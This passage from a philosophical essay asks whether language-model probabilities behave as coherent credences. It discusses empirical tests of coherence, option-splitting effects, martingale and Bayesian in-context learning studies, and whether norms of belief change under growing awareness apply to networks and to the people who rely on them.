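Coherence also depends on how researchers extract the probabilities. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) compared Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, with the open-weight language model Qwen3.8-27B. Each of the 160 test items had three possible labels, exactly one of which was correct. For most items, the labels were that a passage entails a claim, contradicts it or does neither. They obtained Qwen's probabilities both from the chance that its first word would be "yes" or "no" and from the numbers it wrote when asked for probabilities.

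| | Jev | Qwen, first word | Qwen, written figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from 1 of the sum for a statement and its negation | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average sum for the three labels, asked about separately | 1.14 | 0.71 | 1.03 |

Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs when judged by its first word, but in only 10 when judged by its written figures, which accepted both in 47. The first-word method is close to a simplified version of Hofweber and colleagues' definition that counts only "yes" and "no", and it gave the least coherent results. If both methods measure Qwen's credences, Qwen has two sets of them that err in opposite directions. Anyone arguing about what should happen to "the old credences" would first have to specify which set they mean.

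Other tests give mixed results. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports how often five models gave "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. In English, the rate ranged from 0% for three models, including Claude Opus 4.6, to 10% for Mistral Large. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate was 5% in English and 15% in Chinese, although the probability axioms are the same in every language. The same models reversed the expected order in 28% to 33% of questions about dose and response. The axioms alone don't require a larger dose to have a larger effect, though *OptimismBench* counts these reversals as violations too.

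Probabilities read from inside the network can also be incoherent. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether conditional probabilities estimated by probes satisfied four inequalities. In every model and subject area, at most 0.206% of cases satisfied all four. Exact coherence is therefore rare, but the estimates may still be close to coherent, because the test counts violations of any size as failures.

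### Splitting an option and adding one

Conservatism implies that dividing a possibility into parts should not change its probability. Li and colleagues tested something similar by asking whether the label was "not entailment" and, separately, whether it was "either neutral or contradiction", which describes the same event. Psychologists have found that people tend to judge an event more probable when its parts are listed. Both systems showed the opposite pattern. On average, Jev's probability was 0.050 lower for the listed version than for the negated one, and Qwen's first-word probability was 0.063 lower.

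Every prompt had already defined all three labels, so these shifts show that a change in wording can move a probability by several percentage points without introducing a new possibility. If an experimenter names two kinds of liberal to a model and its probability for "liberal" moves by 0.05, the experimenter can't conclude that the new distinction caused the change. The experiment needs a control in which the prompt changes by about as much without introducing a distinction.

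Jev also gave "neutral" and "contradiction" a higher total probability when Li and colleagues asked about them separately than when they asked about "either neutral or contradiction". The difference averaged 0.137, compared with 0.041 for Qwen's first-word probabilities. Dividing a possibility and adding up Jev's probabilities for the parts will therefore tend to give a higher figure than asking about the whole.

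Neither Potash nor Li and colleagues added a new option to an existing list, which would be closer to expansion. In a multiple-choice question, a language model calculates a score sᵢ for each option's letter and converts the scores to probabilities by the formula

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)).

The ratio of two options' probabilities is exp(sᵢ − sⱼ), which doesn't depend on how many other options there are. Suppose three options have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a fourth is added with the same score as the first. If the old scores stay the same, the probabilities become 0.333, 0.2, 0.133 and 0.333. The old options keep their 5:3:2 ratio, as Reverse Bayesianism requires. But the network recalculates every score from the whole prompt, including the new option, so the formula doesn't guarantee that the ratio stays the same.

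The probabilities in a multiple-choice question must sum to 1, so they are most naturally read as credences given that one of the listed options is correct. On that reading, the fall from 0.5 to 0.333 need not be a change of mind, just as it was not for the agent who reserved some credence for a catch-all. Asking a separate yes/no question about each option avoids this problem, because those answers don't have to sum to 1. The drawback is that Jev's answers to such questions already sum to more than 1 before anyone adds an option.

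### Could a network become aware of something new?

Herrmann and Levinstein distinguish two ways a model's beliefs might change. Training changes the weights, whereas a prompt changes only what the network calculates from them.

Training is the better candidate for acquiring a concept, because it can produce internal features that the network lacked. But it matches awareness growth poorly in other respects. The features develop gradually, so there may be no moment at which a proposition joins the agenda. Text that teaches a network the concept of an ordoliberal also contains evidence about ordoliberals, and the same weight changes may alter the network's answers on other subjects. Conservatism is a norm for an agent whose evidence has stayed the same, which isn't true of a network trained on new text.

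Hofweber and colleagues give a further reason not to apply norms of belief change to training. They regard fine-tuning as an external modification of the model, not as the model's response to reasons. People don't choose what occurs to them either, but once an idea has occurred to Pettigrew's agent, she can use her prior to assess the credences she might adopt. Gallow's argument depends on this step, which the usual training procedure lacks. Training changes the weights in whatever direction reduces the error on the training data.

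A prompt doesn't change a network's weights, so it doesn't change what the network can represent. A user who mentions ordoliberals to a model that has read about them isn't giving it a new concept. This could still count as awareness growth under Steele and Stefánsson's definition, on which an agent is unaware of a possibility if she couldn't take it into account without further reflection. A model that would have ignored ordoliberals unless someone mentioned them is like Mahtani's guest, who knew what a second tenant was but hadn't thought of one. A prompt can also define a new term using familiar ones, which is more like a refinement because the network has to construct the new category from what it can already represent.

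Prompts often also contain evidence. If a user lists a fourth diagnosis, that is some reason to treat it as a serious possibility, as Piermont argued about named variants of a disease. A model that lowers its probabilities for the other three may be responding to that evidence, and Conservatism doesn't forbid this.

A network fits the arguments better than a person does in one respect. A person can't plan for an idea she hasn't had, but a network with fixed weights has a definite response to every prompt, including prompts no one has written yet. Anyone with a copy of the network can enter a prompt and see the response. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that each new conversation starts from the same state, so this test doesn't affect later conversations.

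This makes the Weak Reflection Principle testable. Suppose a model initially gives X a probability of 0.50, but gives it between 0.58 and 0.70 after a prompt mentions one of twenty distinctions, whichever one it is. If someone is certain to mention one of them, the model violates the principle, and a bettor could exploit any system that trades at prices set by the model's probabilities. The bettor would need to know how the model responds to each distinction, but the system's owner could have found that out too by running the same twenty prompts.

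### The martingale test

Researchers have not run that test, but they have tested for the martingale property. This property is stricter than the Weak Reflection Principle because it requires the weights to be the model's own predictions. A language model supplies these weights because it gives a probability to each thing it might write next.

Suppose a model answers the same question twice. It gives option A a probability of 0.6 and option B 0.4 for its first answer. If the first answer is A, it gives A 0.8 for the second, and if the first answer is B, it gives A 0.5. The average is

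0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68,

so the model doesn't have the martingale property. It does satisfy the Weak Reflection Principle, because weights of 1/3 and 2/3 would give 0.6.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, ran a test of this kind on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. They had each model answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its previous answers in its context, for each of 50 questions from three standard sets. On one commonsense question, Llama's average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the series with five answers that the model had given independently prevented most of the drift. Fine-tuning the models so that their early predictions matched their later ones also reduced it.

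Kim and colleagues suggest that a model has a coherent "true" belief that it can't reach immediately, but their accuracy figures make this doubtful. On the commonsense questions, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked directly, only 50% when they used its series of repeated answers, and 78% again when the series began with five independent answers. The two kinds of series seem to lead to different probabilities, and stability alone can't show which, if either, is the model's belief. They accept that the martingale property is necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian inference, and that enforcing it doesn't always improve calibration.

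The test comes from a study of older models, including Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) gave the models simulated data, such as 50 tosses of a biased coin, and let them continue the series. Most models' 25-toss continuations stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, although GPT-4's often didn't. Failures were more common in 100-toss continuations. In a test with normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Falck and colleagues concluded that the models' learning from prompts was not Bayesian.

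Falck and colleagues kept their series fairly short because small errors can accumulate in long ones. If a model has a small chance p of making an error at each step, the chance of at least one error in m steps is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. With p = 0.01, that is 22% for 25 steps and 63% for 100. A model that fails on a long series may therefore still be approximately Bayesian at each step.

*Martingale Score* (2025) applies the idea to reasoning. A Bayesian can't predict from her prior alone whether further thought will raise or lower it. If a model's probabilities tend to rise when they start high and fall when they start low, its reasoning is reinforcing its initial opinion, which the paper calls belief entrenchment. This version averages the changes over many questions instead of weighting them by the model's own predictions. A bettor could exploit a model with entrenched beliefs more easily than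 one whose average drifts in a way he can't foresee, because he would need to know only its starting probability.

None of the three tests introduces a hypothesis that the model had overlooked, because tosses, repeated answers and further reasoning all leave the list of possible answers unchanged. The results are evidence about whether a model's predictions about itself are consistent, as an agent's must be before Reflection can guide her, but not about how models respond to discoveries.

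### What a failed test shows

Failing one of these tests could mean that a model is irrational, but it could also mean that the output is not a credence. In the example with options A and B, 0.68 is the probability that the model gives to A as its second answer before it has written the first. This is coherent as a prediction about text. It looks like a mistake only if we assume that both answers express one unchanging opinion about the question. A text predictor may have learned that people who answer twice often repeat themselves, or that lists of answers follow patterns. Qwen's two conflicting sets of probabilities are also easier to understand if at least one isn't a measure of belief.

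The prompt may also have led the model to infer, reasonably, that the user wanted a variety of answers. Kim and colleagues' instructions included a sample series with varied letters to show the right format. They report that the models took only the layout from it, but the fall in accuracy from 78% to 50% suggests that something about the repeated-answer task changed more than the format.

Hofweber and colleagues add that a model's answers may be incoherent because it learned its training text correctly. Pre-training rewards a network for matching that text, and text from the internet contradicts itself. In a companion study, they trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text whose incoherence they could control, and the model's probabilities tracked that incoherence. They call something arational, rather than irrational, if it isn't subject to rational norms at all, as with a toaster.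 They consider a network that has only learned to predict text arational too, but they think fine-tuning a model to be truthful gives it an aim that incoherent credences make harder to achieve.

Irrationality is the most plausible explanation when the prompt states every number and the model answers the component questions correctly but gets the overall answer wrong. One of Potash's items describes 300 batteries from two production lines and asks what share would keep most of their capacity if all were charged slowly. DeepSeek correctly answered that 54% came from the older line, and that 79.1% of slowly charged batteries from that line and 38.6% from the newer one kept most of their capacity. These figures imply an overall share of 0.54 × 0.791 + 0.46 × 0.386, or 0.605. When asked for that share directly, DeepSeek answered 0.6735, which is the share among the batteries that technicians had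 actually chosen to charge slowly. Ambiguity in the wording or in the meaning of "credence" doesn't explain this error, though a single error is weak evidence about the model in general.

### Do the arguments apply anyway?

One reply is that the arguments set a standard for any system that acts on probabilities, whether or not it has beliefs. This reply is convincing for arguments from bets. Suppose a trading program buys tickets that each pay £1 if a given label applies, using Jev's three separate answers as the prices. A set of three tickets will cost £1.14 on average, and exactly one of them will pay out, so the program will lose an average of 14p per set. A program that sold tickets at Qwen's first-word prices would collect 71p per set on average and pay out £1. The programs' owners lose this money even if neither model believes anything. The argument for the Weak Reflection Principle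 applies in the same way, provided that the system trades both before and after someone mentions a new possibility.

Such losses give the owner a reason to repair the whole system, but the repair may leave the network unchanged. For example, the owner could ask Jev a single multiple-choice question, which gives probabilities that sum to 1. A program could also store the first probability it receives for "liberal" and keep it when a user later mentions two kinds of liberal. The program would then obey Conservatism for refinements, even if the network inside it still gave different answers to the two prompts.

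The opposing reply is that the arguments don't apply to a system that doesn't meet their assumptions. This seems right for the two arguments for Conservatism, since both need an agent who judges new credences by her prior. A language model that receives a new prompt calculates a new output, and its earlier output is not the standard for judging the later one unless a designer makes it so.

The reply is weaker against norms that only require credences to be coherent at a single time. Herrmann and Levinstein treat belief as a matter of degree, and on Potash's test GPT-6.1 Sol came close enough to coherence for its probabilities to be treated as credences for many purposes. Hofweber and colleagues hold that a model tuned for truthfulness ought to satisfy the probability axioms, for the same reason that people should. But they think the Bayesian rule for changing credences doesn't yet apply to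 such a model, because it is unclear what would count as its evidence. If they are right, a model could be required to have coherent probabilities before and after a prompt names a new hypothesis, without having to keep any of its old ones.

The arguments for and against Conservatism do apply in full to a person who relies on the model. A doctor who adopts its probability of 0.5 for a diagnosis as her own credence has an agenda, preferences and a prior. If she then asks about two variants of the disease and the model's answers add up to 0.58, she has to decide whether to keep the 0.5. She also has to decide whether the extra 0.08 reflects anything about her patient, since Li and colleagues found differences of that size between the probability of the whole and the summed probabilities of its parts even when the possibilities stayed the same.
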